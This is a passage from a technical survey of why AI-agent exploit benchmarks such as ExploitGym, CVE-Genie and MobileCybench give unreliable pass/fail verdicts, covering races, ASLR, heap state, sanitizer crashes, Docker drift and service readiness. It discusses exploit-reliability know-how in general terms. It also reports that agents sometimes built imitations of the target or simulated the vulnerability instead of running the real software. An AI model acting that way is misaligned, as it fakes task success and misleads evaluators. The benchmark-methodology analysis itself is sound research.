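Part of this gap could come from the type of memory error. Most of the race bugs involve memory that the kernel has already released, and the agent found such bugs harder even without a race. But within that type, the stronger model still reproduced 6 of 22 race bugs (27%), compared with 36 of 60 bugs without a race (60%). The race itself therefore seems to make bugs harder for these agents, though 24 race bugs are too few to say precisely how much harder.

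Neither these rates nor the team's repeated runs distinguish an agent that misunderstands a race from one whose sound PoC misses the timing window. Pu and colleagues found some evidence of misunderstanding when they removed the agent's debugger. The stronger model's total fell by only one bug. They observe that a debugger rarely helps with races, where the agent has to understand the required overlap and then create it. Missed timing windows explain at least two of the failures.

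The choice of bugs also affects how much a benchmark reveals about races. Pu and colleagues' agent reproduced 57 (67%) of 85 bugs found by Syzbot, an automated system that searches the Linux kernel for crashes. They think the rate was higher than on the first 100 bugs partly because this set includes only bugs that Syzbot could reproduce automatically, which leaves out many that depend on chance. A benchmark that accepts a task only if its reference PoC crashes the target on every rerun applies a similar filter. Its verdicts will be more stable, but it will contain fewer of the race bugs on which agents do worst.

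## Memory layout, randomisation and leftover state

An exploit that doesn't depend on a race can still fail at random, because its effect depends on what is in the memory it corrupts. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a username and then copies in 72. The extra eight bytes overwrite whatever comes next, which can differ between runs even when the input is the same. If they overwrite unused padding, the program carries on as normal. If they overwrite part of an image, a few pixels change colour. If they overwrite an address that the program is about to use, the program may crash, or it may do something useful to the attacker.

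Bugs that use memory after the program has released it also depend on layout, but what the program has since stored in that memory matters more.

### Address randomisation

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) is a defence that places a program's code, libraries and data at new random addresses each time the program starts. Linux moves them in steps of 4,096 bytes, so the lowest 12 bits of an address stay the same and only some of the higher bits vary. An exploit that needs an address must either obtain it during the run, which can be perfectly reliable, or guess it.

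If an exploit needs b random bits to match by chance, one try succeeds with probability 2^−b. For b = 4, that is 1/16, or about 6%, so a checker that runs the exploit only once will reject it about 94% of the time. Sixteen tries, each with a newly randomised layout, succeed at least once with probability 1 − (15/16)¹⁶, or about 64%, and it takes 47 tries to reach 95%.

With many more bits, guessing becomes impractical. Ubuntu's 64-bit kernels used 28 random bits until an update in early 2024, according to the blog post *Linux ASLR update crashes AddressSanitizer* (2024). At ten tries a second, guessing all 28 would take 310 days on average. ASLR therefore makes a verdict flaky mainly when an exploit has only a few bits left to guess. Wang and colleagues report that some agents in ExploitGym got past ASLR this way.

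Their main experiments ran with ASLR off, which removes this source of chance but makes the target less realistic. In one, GPT-5.4 wrote a V8 exploit that assumed a fixed address for the engine, and the agent no longer succeeded on that task once the team turned the defences back on. Across all tasks, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to 21. These figures don't measure reliability, because the agents attempted the tasks again instead of rerunning their old exploits, and the team enabled other defences along with ASLR.

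### Tries that share one layout

The 64% figure assumes a new layout for every try, which many test setups don't provide. A program gets new addresses when it starts. If a server handles each connection in a copy of itself, every copy has the same addresses, even after an earlier copy has crashed. Kernel ASLR picks an address at boot, and that address stays the same for every try until the next reboot.

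The table shows the chance of at least one success for b = 4.

| Tries | New layout for every try | One layout, same guess each time | One layout, different guess each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 48% | 6% | 63% |
| 16 | 64% | 6% | 100% |

If an exploit contains a fixed guess, ten reruns within one boot either all pass or all fail, so they provide no more information than a single run. Someone who happened to see ten passes would conclude that the exploit almost always works, although it would fail after 15 out of 16 reboots.

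Reruns are often only partly correlated. A fixed kernel address might determine part of the outcome, while the exploit's timing still varies from run to run. If every pair among n reruns has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reruns. Ten reruns with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 therefore give a less precise average than two independent ones.

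A virtual machine snapshot taken after boot includes the kernel's address and the rest of the memory, so every trial restored from it starts with the same layout. HAVE starts all its trials from such a snapshot. The trials may well be independent for that layout, but the measured reliability could be quite different for another. In ExploitGym, reconnecting to a kernel task produces a new kernel address if the new virtual machine boots from scratch.

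### The state of the heap

The heap is the memory that a program reserves and releases through an allocator as it runs. The Linux kernel's allocator groups objects of similar size into slots and keeps a list of free slots for each processor. The slot an object gets depends on all earlier use of that list. In the kernel that Zeng and colleagues tested, version 4.15, the slots in new memory start in a predictable order, but a few operations shuffle them. *Take a Step Further* lists free-list randomisation as one of the protections that most real Linux systems enable, so on those systems the slot order may be unpredictable even in new memory.

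Zeng and colleagues watched the kernel while exploits ran and identified four reasons they failed. The heap may already be in an unknown order when the exploit starts. Another process may take a slot that the exploit has just freed and needs back. The scheduler may move the exploit to another processor, where it allocates from a different free list. The kernel also delays freeing some memory, so the exploit must wait for an uncertain time while other processes can disturb the heap.

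They also counted background heap operations across 13 size classes. An idle machine performed about six per second on each processor, and a machine running their web-server load performed about 252,000. For 256-byte objects alone, the rate rose from about one per second to nearly 58,000. If an exploit needs a slot in that class to stay free for a millisecond, the slot will almost always be undisturbed on the idle machine, but on the busy one about 58 operations will occur in that class during that time.

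The extra traffic was very uneven, reaching only 1.6 operations per second for 96-byte objects under the same load. One of the tested exploits targets objects of this size, and its success rate still fell from 90% to 62%, so most of that drop probably has another cause, such as moves between processors. An exploit for a different bug succeeded 14% of the time on the idle machine, while a version confined to a single processor, which prevents such moves, succeeded 99.7% of the time. A checker that gives its virtual machines a different number of processors could therefore change an exploit's reliability considerably.

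The type of bug matters too. The table groups the 17 human-written exploits from the study, in their basic versions without stabilising steps.

| Type of bug | Exploits | Median success, idle | Median success, busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing past the end of an object | 5 | 22% | 5% |
| Using released memory or releasing it twice | 12 | 91% | 21% |

Exploits that write past the end of an object need a particular object next to it in memory, so an unknown starting order makes them less reliable even when nothing else is running. None of the five succeeded more than 34% of the time on an idle machine.

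These basic versions make finished exploits look less reliable than they are. For 12 of the bugs, the team also tested public exploits with the stabilising steps their human authors included. Their median success rate was 81% on the idle machine and 60% on the busy one, though one exploit dropped from 99.3% to 0.5%.

The second study of human-written exploits, *Take a Step Further*, found a similar effect of load. It tested three versions of an exploit for each of ten bugs, running every version 1,000 times on an idle system and 1,000 times under stress-ng, a program that generates artificial load. Of the 30 versions, 25 succeeded less often under load. The median success rate for the three kinds of exploit fell from 89% to 58%, from 99% to 86%, and from 99% to 74%.

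The two studies tested some of the same bugs, and their results can differ sharply under load. For one bug, both tested the same kind of exploit and measured about 99% reliability on an idle machine. Under load, Zeng and colleagues measured 99.7%, while *Take a Step Further* reports 58%. The teams adapted their exploits separately, so differences in the code may explain some of the gap, but they also used different programs to create the load. A reliability figure for a "busy" machine therefore means little without a description of what the machine was doing.

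Expert judgement is a poor substitute for these measurements. Zeng and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had written kernel exploits, and seven believed that one common stabilising technique helps with every type of heap bug. On the idle machine, the technique reduced the success rate of 9 of the 12 exploits that involve freed memory. Neither study tested exploits written by AI agents, so the success rates may not apply to those, but the heap would disrupt them in the same ways.

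### Leftover values, seeds and clocks

Uninitialised memory is memory that a program has reserved but not yet written to, and it holds whatever was there before. Linux clears memory before giving it to a new process, so early in a run these bytes are often zero. Later, the allocator hands out memory that the program has already used, which can contain almost anything. A bug that needs a nonzero value may therefore not trigger in a short run but appear in a long one. If the leftover value is an address, ASLR also changes it each time the program starts.

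MemorySanitizer, which finds such bugs, tracks which bytes the program has written and doesn't rely on their contents, so its reports should be more repeatable than the damage these bugs cause in an ordinary build. But an exploit that needs a specific leftover value works only if an earlier operation left that value in the right place.

Many programs also choose a random seed at startup and use it to vary the order in which they store data, so that outsiders can't predict it. A different order can change the sequence of memory requests, and therefore the heap layout. Rerunning the exploit on a fresh instance usually produces a new seed, so repeated runs give a fair sample of the variation.

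A seed taken from the clock may not change between reruns. If the program reads the time in whole seconds, ten reruns that start in the same second get the same seed and may provide no more evidence than one. Running them in parallel makes this more likely. If the target runs a housekeeping task once a minute, an exploit's chance of success may also depend on when in that minute it starts, even if no seed comes from the clock.

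### How a sanitizer changes the result

AddressSanitizer, which detects most invalid memory accesses, changes the memory layout of the program it checks. It places guard zones around objects and delays the reuse of freed memory. A write a few bytes past the end of an object lands in a guard zone, so AddressSanitizer reports it every time.

The sanitizer can miss bugs too. It keeps only a limited amount of released memory out of reuse. If the program releases enough other memory before it misuses an old block, that block may already be back in use, and the invalid access then looks valid. An overflow can also skip over the guard zone and land inside another object, depending on the layout.

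A PoC may therefore crash the sanitizer build on every run and have no visible effect on the ordinary build, or the reverse. An exploit designed for the ordinary build will usually fail on the sanitizer build because its target is no longer next to the corrupted object. Other build options can also change the memory layout. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues compile each ordinary program separately for different combinations of defences, so an exploit's reliability may differ between these builds.

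### When randomisation broke the sanitizers

Sanitizers can themselves be flaky. *Linux ASLR update crashes AddressSanitizer* describes a C program that began to crash on about one start in four or five after some Linux distributions raised the number of random address bits from 28 to 32. It still crashed when reduced to an empty program. Setting the number of bits back to 28 solved the problem.

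thurston (2023), in *Re-land 'ASan'*, a change to the LLVM compiler project, explains that the cause was AddressSanitizer's fixed allocator address, hexadecimal 600000000000. Linux placed the program at hexadecimal 555555555554 plus a random shift. With 28 bits of randomness, even the largest shift leaves the program well below the allocator. With 32 bits, the shift can be 16 times larger, and if all shifts are equally likely, about a third of starts put the program above the allocator's starting address. Some of these starts should be harmless because the program lands beyond the allocator's region, so a crash on one start in four or five is about what we would expect.

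These crashes can look like evidence of a bug. In Arch Linux's *Binaries built with libasan randomly segfault with kernel 6.7.arch3-1*, a program that only prints "Hello world" sometimes stops with an AddressSanitizer report of an invalid memory access. Suppose this happens on 20% of starts, independently on each build. A differential check that accepts any sanitizer crash would then pass a useless PoC 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8), when the vulnerable build crashes at startup and the patched one doesn't. It would also fail a reliable PoC 20% of the time, when the patched build crashes at startup.

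Requiring the expected type of error at the expected location would stop the useless PoC from passing. But the reliable PoC would then need a clean start on the vulnerable build. If any crash on the patched build still counts as a failure, it would need a clean start there too, and would pass only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Running an empty input 20 times would have about a 99% chance of revealing the problem.

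The reports of these failures come from ordinary software projects, but exploit benchmarks use the same tools. An old container image keeps its old sanitizer even when the host's kernel is newer. *All TSAN-enabled builds fail in AWS-based GitLab CI jobs* reports that builds with ThreadSanitizer, a tool that detects races, began to fail after the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which develops the BIND name server, refreshed a container image. The same image still seemed to work on ISC's own machines, which had older kernels. In the bug report *ThreadSanitizer*, Andric isolated the kernel's effect more directly by running one executable on one machine under two kernel versions. The executable detected a race under the older kernel and stopped with an error under the newer one.

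Newer sanitizers avoid some of these failures by restarting the program without ASLR when its layout doesn't fit. LLVM's *[msan] Re-exec with no ASLR if memory layout is incompatible on Linux* (2024) adds this to MemorySanitizer, and Andric describes the same approach in newer versions of ThreadSanitizer. The restart prevents the crash but makes the layout less random, because some runs keep their random addresses and the rest use the standard ones. MemorySanitizer's first check prints no warning, because a warning could make tests fail. A checker may therefore mix the two kinds of run without recording which was which, and a PoC that depends on layout could be more reliable in one kind than in the other.

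## Changes in images, dependencies and kernels

The sanitizer crashes began when some Linux distributions changed a single setting. An update to a compiler, a library or a package server can also change a verdict, even if nobody touches the benchmark. Unlike a chance failure, environment drift often makes a sound exploit fail on every rerun.

### Recipes and images

Docker, a widely used tool for running containers, builds an image from a text file of instructions called a Dockerfile. A short Dockerfile might start from an existing image that contains Python, install a list of packages, copy in a program and set the command that launches it. The finished image is a fixed set of files, but the build downloads many of them from servers that other people run. Building from the same Dockerfile a year later may therefore produce a different image or fail.

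A benchmark can distribute its targets as Dockerfiles or as built images. A Dockerfile is easier to inspect and modify, and it takes up only a few kilobytes, which is attractive when the built environments are as large as CyberGym's. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) reviewed the literature and found that some papers claim a shared Dockerfile guarantees the same environment, while others warn that a later rebuild is very unlikely to recreate the original image.

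### How a rebuild changes the target

A Dockerfile usually identifies its starting image by a tag, such as "python:3.13-slim". When the publisher releases an update, it moves the tag to the new image, and later builds of the same Dockerfile start from different files.

The next instructions usually install packages. If an instruction names a package without a version, the package manager installs the newest version it can find. Pinning one package's version may not pin the versions of its dependencies. A newer library can remove the vulnerability, or keep it but allocate memory in a different order, which changes the heap layout that an exploit relies on.

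Package servers also drop old releases. Debian, a Linux distribution, eventually moves the packages for an old release to an archive at a different address. A Dockerfile based on that release still contains the old address, so the build stops with an obvious error. This particularly affects vulnerability benchmarks because their targets are often old.

If the Dockerfile compiles the target from source, a newer compiler can also change the result. It may place a function's variables in a different order, merge two functions or turn on a protection that used to be optional. The source code still contains the vulnerability, but the distances and addresses an exploit needs may have changed. A PoC that only has to produce a sanitizer report will usually still work, but an exploit written for the old layout may not. If the flaw is undefined behaviour, the compiler occasionally removes the faulty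 operation when it optimises the code, so the compiled program no longer contains the vulnerability.

### A rebuild that removes the vulnerability

Suppose a benchmark task requires a malformed image file that crashes an image converter. The flaw is in a library the converter uses to read images, and the Dockerfile installs it from a Linux distribution without specifying a version. In March, the distribution still supplies the vulnerable version. The task's author builds the Docker image, confirms that the reference PoC crashes the converter, and publishes the Dockerfile.

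In April, the distribution releases a fix. In May, another team builds the Dockerfile on a new machine, which installs the fixed library without a warning. An agent reads the vulnerable source code supplied with the task, identifies the flaw, and writes a file that would have crashed the program in the March image. The program in the May image rejects the file and exits normally, so the checker records a fail for the agent.

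The checker correctly reports that the file didn't crash this target, but no file could have triggered the intended flaw, so the result doesn't measure the agent's ability. Reruns would all fail too. A differential check wouldn't help either, because neither the supposedly vulnerable build nor the patched one crashes, just as with a useless PoC. The damage may be greater if the agent can test its file during the task, because it may abandon a correct analysis and use the rest of its budget on a wrong one.

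The author may not be able to reproduce the problem, because Docker saves the result of each instruction and normally reuses it while that instruction and the steps before it stay the same. A rebuild on the author's machine can therefore still contain the March library. Two teams could build the same Dockerfile on the same day and get different targets.

Running the reference PoC on the May image would reveal the problem, because it would fail too. Checking the library's version would also help, but the check has to read the full package version, since distributions often add a security fix to the version they already supply and change only the last part of the version number.

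An environment can also contain the wrong version from the start. In *CVE-Genie* (2026), Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues report that agents setting up vulnerable software repeatedly installed the latest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one. One example involves sqlparse, a Python library that parses database queries, which has a flaw in versions before 0.5.0. CVE-Genie's first checker for this flaw didn't verify the installed version. A second agent criticised the checker, and the revised one ran only if the version was below 0.5.0.

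### How often rebuilt images differ

Malka and colleagues also measured how much Docker images change when someone rebuilds them. They collected 5,298 builds that had succeeded in GitHub's automated workflows between July and October 2023 and repeated them less than two years later, and 3,836 (72%) succeeded again.

To compare contents, they needed the original images, but many were gone. They could retrieve 1,541 of the 3,620 images whose original location they knew. Storing an image therefore fixes its contents only for as long as someone keeps it. They ended up with 1,116 pairs of original and rebuilt images, and could list the installed packages for both images in 1,096 of them. The table shows how many rebuilt images matched under increasingly strict definitions. In a version number such as 2.4.1, the major version is 2 and the minor version is 4.

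| What stayed the same | Matching images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The set of packages, ignoring versions | 573 of 1,096 | 52% |
| Every package's major version | 406 of 1,096 | 37% |
| Every package's major and minor version | 271 of 1,096 | 25% |
| Every package's exact version | 70 of 1,096 | 6% |
| The contents of every file | 4 of 1,116 | 0.4% |
| The hash of the whole image | None | 0% |

Most of the version changes were small. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version, but fewer than 3% had changed their major or minor version. Small updates are supposed to keep a program working as before, which is fairly reassuring for ordinary software but less so for a vulnerability benchmark, because security fixes often come in small updates.

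The failed builds are harder to explain. Malka and colleagues could attribute only 43 of the 1,462 failures to a missing starting image. They also repeated the builds on their own machines with different versions of Docker, so time wasn't the only difference. Dockerfiles from Docker's official library did better, with 106 of 121 (88%) still building. But following recommended practices explained only about 5% of the variation in build success and 12% of the variation in exact package versions. Much of the drift may therefore come from outside the Dockerfile, for example changes in the starting image.

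Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tested whether two builds match when run close together. Of 2,000 sampled GitHub projects that had changed a Dockerfile in 2024, 1,123 (56%) had a Dockerfile that would build. This figure isn't comparable with the 72% above, because those builds had all succeeded once, whereas some of Solarin's Dockerfiles may never have worked outside their authors' own setup. The 1,123 also excludes projects that the pipeline couldn't download or that timed out.

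Solarin then built each working Dockerfile twice with the same tools. Only 30 (2.7%) produced identical images. Another 209 (18.6%) did so after Solarin set all timestamps to a fixed value, and the remaining 884 (78.7%) still differed. Among the differing images, 43% had different system logs, 37% had different caches or databases, and 20% had different compiled files. Both builds ran on one platform, so the study mostly measures variation within a single setup and provides little information about drift over months or between machines.

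### Identical files and identical behaviour

Exploit verification does not need images to be identical bit for bit. If two images differ only in the date inside an installation log, an exploit will almost certainly work equally well on both. When Solarin tried to rebuild an official image for the Go programming language, two of its five layers (the sets of files that make up an image) differed from the published version, apparently because of timestamps and other metadata. The layer containing the Go tools was identical.

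Differences in compiled files need a closer look. Some are harmless, such as changes in the timestamps that Python stores in its compiled files by default. But if functions have moved in a compiled C program, an exploit that depends on their addresses may fail.

Malka and colleagues call two images functionally equivalent when they contain the same packages at the same versions. This is a sensible approximation, but it doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. Their tool reads package managers' records, so it can miss a program that the Dockerfile compiles from source. Two images with matching package lists could therefore contain differently compiled targets.

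Neither study ran the rebuilt programs to compare their behaviour, so their results don't show how many exploits would stop working. The 6% of images with exactly the same package versions probably greatly underestimates how many tasks would still work after a rebuild, since most packages in an image have nothing to do with a particular flaw. The 72% that still built is probably an overestimate, because a successful build may contain a patched version of the vulnerable library. Estimating the real figure would require rebuilding a benchmark's images and running the reference exploits on them.

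### The same image on a different host

Keeping the original image avoids all of these changes, but not a change in the host's kernel, such as the one behind the ThreadSanitizer error that Andric reported. Checking the image's hash can't detect this kind of drift because the image hasn't changed.

When the kernel is the target, its exact build matters even more. Wang and colleagues explain in ExploitGym that a different version or configuration can change a kernel's behaviour so much that an exploit has to be tailored to each build. Even when the kernel matches, the physical processor can differ.

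The standard C library on Linux chooses its memory-copying routine according to what the processor supports, and different routines may copy bytes in different orders. The order makes no difference in a correct program, but if a bug makes the source and destination overlap, the same input can leave different bytes in memory on machines with different processors.

The type of processor can have a much larger effect. In *ReproBench* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues asked agents to reproduce flaws in firmware, the software built into devices such as routers. The agents ran on a computer with an ARM processor. Of the 450 runs, 16 triggered the real flaw, and 6 of those involved a device whose firmware was also built for ARM. Those six runs could execute the firmware directly, while firmware built for a different type of processor needs an emulator, a program that imitates the missing hardware. On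 an Intel computer, this task would also have needed an emulator and would probably have been harder.

Speed and memory use can affect the verdict directly when the checker relies on a threshold. Some flaws let an attacker exhaust a service's resources without crashing it, and Ullah and colleagues found that CVE-Genie confirmed these flaws using limits on time or memory. One checker used a cutoff of 3 seconds and another used 300 megabytes of peak memory. They warn that a working exploit could pass on one machine and fail on another. A harmless input could also pass if a slow machine takes more than 3 seconds to process it.

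### JavaScript tests that depend on the environment

A study of ordinary software tests separates environment drift from chance more clearly than the Docker studies do. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests*, Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) ran the tests of 116 popular projects ten times in each of nine environments. The environments combined three operating systems (Linux, macOS and Windows) with three versions of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

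The study found failures that depended on the environment in 65 projects. In 39, the failure affected the whole project, for example because a package didn't work on one operating system. In 28, it affected individual tests, 1,355 in total. A few projects had both problems. Only five projects had tests that were flaky for other reasons, such as a slow database.

These numbers probably overstate the risk for exploit benchmarks, which mostly run on Linux. The operating system alone caused failures in 28 projects, and most of those failures occurred on Windows. Changing only the Node.js version, which is more like rebuilding a Dockerfile after its tag has moved, caused failures in just five projects. Another 16 had failures that involved both. But the three Node.js versions were only a few years apart, and a benchmark of old vulnerabilities may involve much larger gaps.

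One of the failing tests, in a project called Pug, checked for particular wording in an error message. It passed on Node.js 15 but failed on versions 18, 20 and 22, where the wording is different. An exploit checker that searches a crash report for an exact phrase could fail for the same reason, even when the exploit still triggers the flaw.

In 77% of the affected projects, the failures appeared on the first run after the environment changed. A single test run after each change would therefore catch most of these problems, although one case appeared only on the last of ten runs.

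### An audit of vulnerability-validation artifacts

In August 2026, Chen examined whether other people could still run the artifacts (published code and data) behind research on automated vulnerability validation (*From Runnable to Verifiable*, 2026). Chen identified 104 papers that used language models or agents to validate real vulnerabilities, and 59 of them had an artifact that was still online. Two more artifacts had been available at the first check, but their temporary links had expired by the time Chen tried to download them.

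Chen then ran 18 of the available artifacts from a clean snapshot. Ten, including SEC-bench, completed their stated workflows unmodified. One more worked after a repair that changed only the environment, and the other seven failed even with such repairs. Installing the missing packages took between 7 seconds and about two minutes.

Many of these failures weren't caused by drift. Five artifacts had no list of required packages in the expected place, and two had a list that the standard Python installer couldn't read. These problems could have existed on the day of publication. Four artifacts also needed outside services or datasets, which may have been available when the authors ran them. Some artifacts had more than one problem. The sample therefore shows how often a newcomer can run this kind of research artifact, but not how quickly such artifacts stop working.

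Chen also examined a benchmark of 102 vulnerabilities in which each case came with build scripts and a claimed pass or fail. A pilot covered 20 cases, ten of them claimed passes. On a clean snapshot, only three of those ten produced a signal that the vulnerability had been triggered. Three more cases in the pilot produced a signal after repairs that changed one to three lines of a Dockerfile or build script. The repairs redirected package downloads to Debian's archive or fixed an incompatibility with the command shell, and they did not change the exploits or checkers.

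Chen traces most of the failures to retired package sources, PoCs that didn't compile, and defects in the artifacts. Retired sources are clearly drift, and a compilation error may be drift if a newer compiler rejects the code. But some cases may never have worked. Three of nine claimed failures also produced a signal on the clean snapshot, about the same proportion as among the claimed passes. In 58 of the 102 cases, the script named a different vulnerability from the one it was supposed to test.

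A restored signal doesn't prove the repaired environment is correct, since 20 of the 30 signals Chen could check also appeared on the patched build. In two of these cases, the original starting image already contained the fix, so the signal couldn't have come from the intended flaw. Drift also makes this check less reliable, because some of the patched builds relied on retired package sources that had never received a fix, so those builds may not have been patched.

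Chen, the sole author, describes the results as exploratory. All the individual cases come from one benchmark, and the planned statistical tests need cases from more papers. Each container had only two processors and 2 gigabytes of memory, which may have caused some large targets to fail. The audit is good evidence that retired package sources can break a task and that a small repair can sometimes restore it, but the rates may differ a lot in other benchmarks.

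### What it costs to rebuild vulnerable software

When Wang and colleagues recompiled ExploitGym's ordinary programs without sanitizers, they encountered missing dependencies, incompatible compilers and build tools, and stale files from earlier builds, but eventually assembled 520 tasks from 161 projects. For the V8 JavaScript engine, they started with 403 candidates that had a PoC and a known patch. They built V8 as it was before each patch, checked that the PoC triggered the bug, and kept 185 (46%). Some of the others may have been dropped because the PoC didn't work, not because the build failed.

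This kind of selection may also change what a benchmark measures. Programs that are easy to rebuild probably have fewer dependencies and better instructions than those the team has to discard. If they are also easier to attack, an agent will score higher than it would on the full set of candidates.

The cost is clearer for CVE-Genie because it automates the whole process. Ullah and colleagues ran it on 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025, with up to three attempts at each. It reproduced 428 (51%), at an average model cost of $2.77 per vulnerability. They compare this with an earlier manual effort that took more than 3,600 hours to reproduce 368 vulnerabilities, or about ten hours each. The comparison is rough because the manual project covered only memory errors on Linux, while CVE-Genie covered many types of flaw and failed to reproduce almost half of the vulnerabilities.

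Setting up the software was the slowest step, and every later step depended on it. In a preliminary test on 60 vulnerabilities, the best of the cheaper models set up the right software for 32. More capable models would have cost $10 to $20 per vulnerability, so the team didn't use them for setup. The main experiment had a limit of $5 and 45 minutes per vulnerability. Of the 413 failures, 198 ran out of money or time on all three attempts. About 160 of those ran out of money, roughly 65 of them while still building the project. Attempts on compiled programs were more likely to run out of time, because one failed build could take 10 to 15 minutes.

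CVE-Genie reproduced only 11 of 15 vulnerabilities without their security advisories, the public notices that describe a flaw, although it could reliably reproduce all 15 with them. The failures were mainly in setup and verification, because advisories often specify which versions to install. Seven of the 841 vulnerabilities couldn't work in CVE-Genie's Linux virtual machine because they required Windows or macOS.

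The reported success rate may also be too low. Ullah and colleagues manually checked 50 reported successes, and all were correct. But among 50 reported failures, they found 12 correct exploits that CVE-Genie had rejected because its logs didn't contain enough proof. If the same proportion holds for all 413 failures, about 100 more vulnerabilities had a working exploit, and the success rate would be about 63%.

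When a successful run ends, CVE-Genie saves a snapshot of the virtual machine along with the exploit and checker, so later users don't have to repeat the setup. The snapshot is only useful if the agent built the real software. Ullah and colleagues found that when setup failed, agents sometimes built a simplified imitation of the program instead. In 45.3% of the 450 firmware runs by He and colleagues, agents also simulated the vulnerability without running the real device's software. An exploit may work against such an imitation on every rerun, even if it would fail against the real program.

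## Network and service state

A saved image can keep every file in a web application the same, but the application's programs still have to start, locate each other and exchange messages on every run. Most applications need at least a web server and a database, usually in separate containers, and the exploit and checker need to reach them too. A correct exploit can fail on a vulnerable application because one of these programs isn't ready in time or can't be reached.

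### From start-up to verdict

Suppose a bookshop's website has a flaw that lets an ordinary customer create an administrator account. The benchmark runs the web server, the database and the exploit in three containers on a private network. The checker runs outside the network and requests the list of administrators from the web server.

The checker reaches the web server through a port, a number that identifies which program on the host should receive a message. If the server from the previous trial hasn't stopped yet, it still holds the port and the new server can't start. Docker reports an error, but a badly written benchmark may ignore it. If it does, the checker queries the old server, finds the account that the previous exploit created, and records a false pass.

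The database has to create its tables before it can accept connections. By default, Docker treats a container as started once its main process is running, which can be several seconds earlier. Some web servers retry the connection during this gap, but others exit, so a database that is one second late can invalidate the trial.

The web server finds the database by a name, such as "db", which Docker translates into a network address. The lookup fails if the database container has stopped or joined a different network. Lookups of names outside the benchmark can also fail, because many benchmarks block internet access. If the bookshop looks up a payment company's address during the attack, it may wait for an answer until the exploit runs out of time. Chen lists one of the audit's 20 pilot cases as an environment failure involving name resolution.

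Next, the exploit logs in as a customer and receives a session token, a string that identifies the logged-in user in later requests. A token saved from an earlier server usually won't work, because the new server has no record of it. Even a fresh token can expire if the exploit runs too long. In MobileCybench, the benchmark of attacks on Android applications, Zhang and colleagues tell agents attacking a server not to rely on anything they created during development unless it belongs to the standard starting data. They also tell agents to run the finished script from a clean state before submitting it.

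A target website may have a rate limit, which caps the number of requests from one address in a given time. If it allows five logins a minute and the exploit needs two, the third execution within a minute fails. A fresh instance of the website resets the count if the website stores it, but not if a shared server in front of several targets does. Exploits running in parallel may also share an address, in which case their combined requests can reach the limit.

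After the verdict, the benchmark removes the containers, but this doesn't always delete the data. Docker can keep a database in a volume, a storage area that outlives the container. If the next trial reuses the volume, an administrator account left over from the previous trial can let a broken exploit pass, or make a working one fail because the username is already taken.

Even rare faults add up over several steps. If a trial depends on six independent steps that each work 99% of the time, about 6% of trials will fail, and an exploit that never fails by itself will appear to be 94% reliable.

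When MobileCybench replays an attack on a server, it starts a new phone emulator and server, then runs the exploit for up to ten minutes. Next, it clears the victim's app, logs the victim in and adds the victim's data before probes check for damage. With the Moodle application, the emulated phone's graphics could crash during the burst of activity at login, so Zhang and colleagues switched to different graphics software for the replays.

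### Waiting on a slow machine

The simplest way to handle a late database is to wait for a fixed time before running the exploit. A readiness probe instead asks the service repeatedly whether it can do its job and starts the exploit once it can. (It is unrelated to MobileCybench's probes, which test for damage after an attack.)

Suppose the bookshop website takes 12 seconds to become ready on an ordinary machine and the exploit takes another 5. A slow machine takes three times as long for both, so the website is ready after 36 seconds and the exploit takes another 15. The table shows the results for the same working exploit, with all times measured from start-up.

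| Waiting method | Ordinary machine | Slow machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay of 20 seconds | Passes at 25 seconds | Fails at 20 seconds, when the website isn't ready |
| Readiness probe with no time limit | Passes at 17 seconds | Passes at 51 seconds |
| Readiness probe with a 45-second limit for the whole trial | Passes at 17 seconds | Times out after the exploit has run for 9 of its 15 seconds |

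A longer fixed delay would fix the first failure on this machine, but it would waste time on faster machines and could still be too short on slower ones. The exploit in the last row timed out mainly because the website took 36 of the 45 seconds to start. Starting the exploit's clock when the service is ready would prevent this, but a separate start-up limit is still useful because a broken service may never become ready. If the service exceeds that limit, the checker should record an environment error because the exploit never ran.

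A readiness probe can pass while parts of the target aren't working. The web server's port may be open while the database is down, and the home page may load even though customers can't log in. A test login is stronger evidence that the target is ready, but it can change the target by using up part of the rate limit or adding a session to the database.

The checker, the program that judges the attack, has to be ready too. In CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on real web vulnerabilities, the web application and the checker started at the same time, and the result could depend on which finished first. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report fixing this race and adopting more conservative timeouts and retry counts. They don't report how many verdicts the race had changed or in which direction, so readers can't correct older scores for it.

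Rerunning an exploit changes what the verdict means, because an unreliable exploit gets another chance to pass. Repeating a service's readiness check has little effect on the verdict's meaning.

### Attacks that disable the target

Some attacks aim to make a service stop responding, so the checker has to treat a lack of response as evidence of success. But a service can also fail to respond because it started late, ran out of memory or lost its network connection.

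Suppose 5% of submitted exploits disable the service, and a fault in the test setup silences the service in 3% of the other trials. Out of 1,000 submissions, 50 pass correctly and about 29 pass by mistake, so more than a third of the passes are wrong. The problem is worst when real successes are rare, as they tend to be on hard tasks.

Checking the service just before the attack removes the cases where it was already down. It can't rule out a fault that happens during the attack, so the benchmark also needs to run harmless submissions and measure how often the service stops responding without an attack.

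An exploit can also disable a service by accident. Suppose the bookshop exploit creates its administrator account and then crashes the web server. The checker can't retrieve the list of administrators from the server, and if it treats the lack of a response as failure, it rejects a working exploit. Restarting the server may help if the account is in the database, but not if the account existed only in memory or if the start-up script restores the original data. Reading the database directly avoids the restart, provided the database is intact and the server had finished writing to it.

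MobileCybench has rules for distinguishing attack damage from infrastructure failures. If every failing probe also reports a missing log, blocked access or an infrastructure error, the harness doesn't count the attack as a success. This rule prevents many false passes, but it could reject an attack that destroyed the evidence the probes needed.

For six runs with a malicious app, Zhang and colleagues ran the probes before the attack as well as after it. A change to data, access or availability counted only if the probes showed that the target was secure before the attack and compromised afterwards, so a service that was down both times couldn't result in a pass. They couldn't use this comparison for attacks on the server, because in those runs the harness adds the victim's data after the exploit.

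MobileCybench provides little evidence of how well these rules handle attacks that disable a service. Agents triggered 34 different probes in the experiment, only one of which tested availability.
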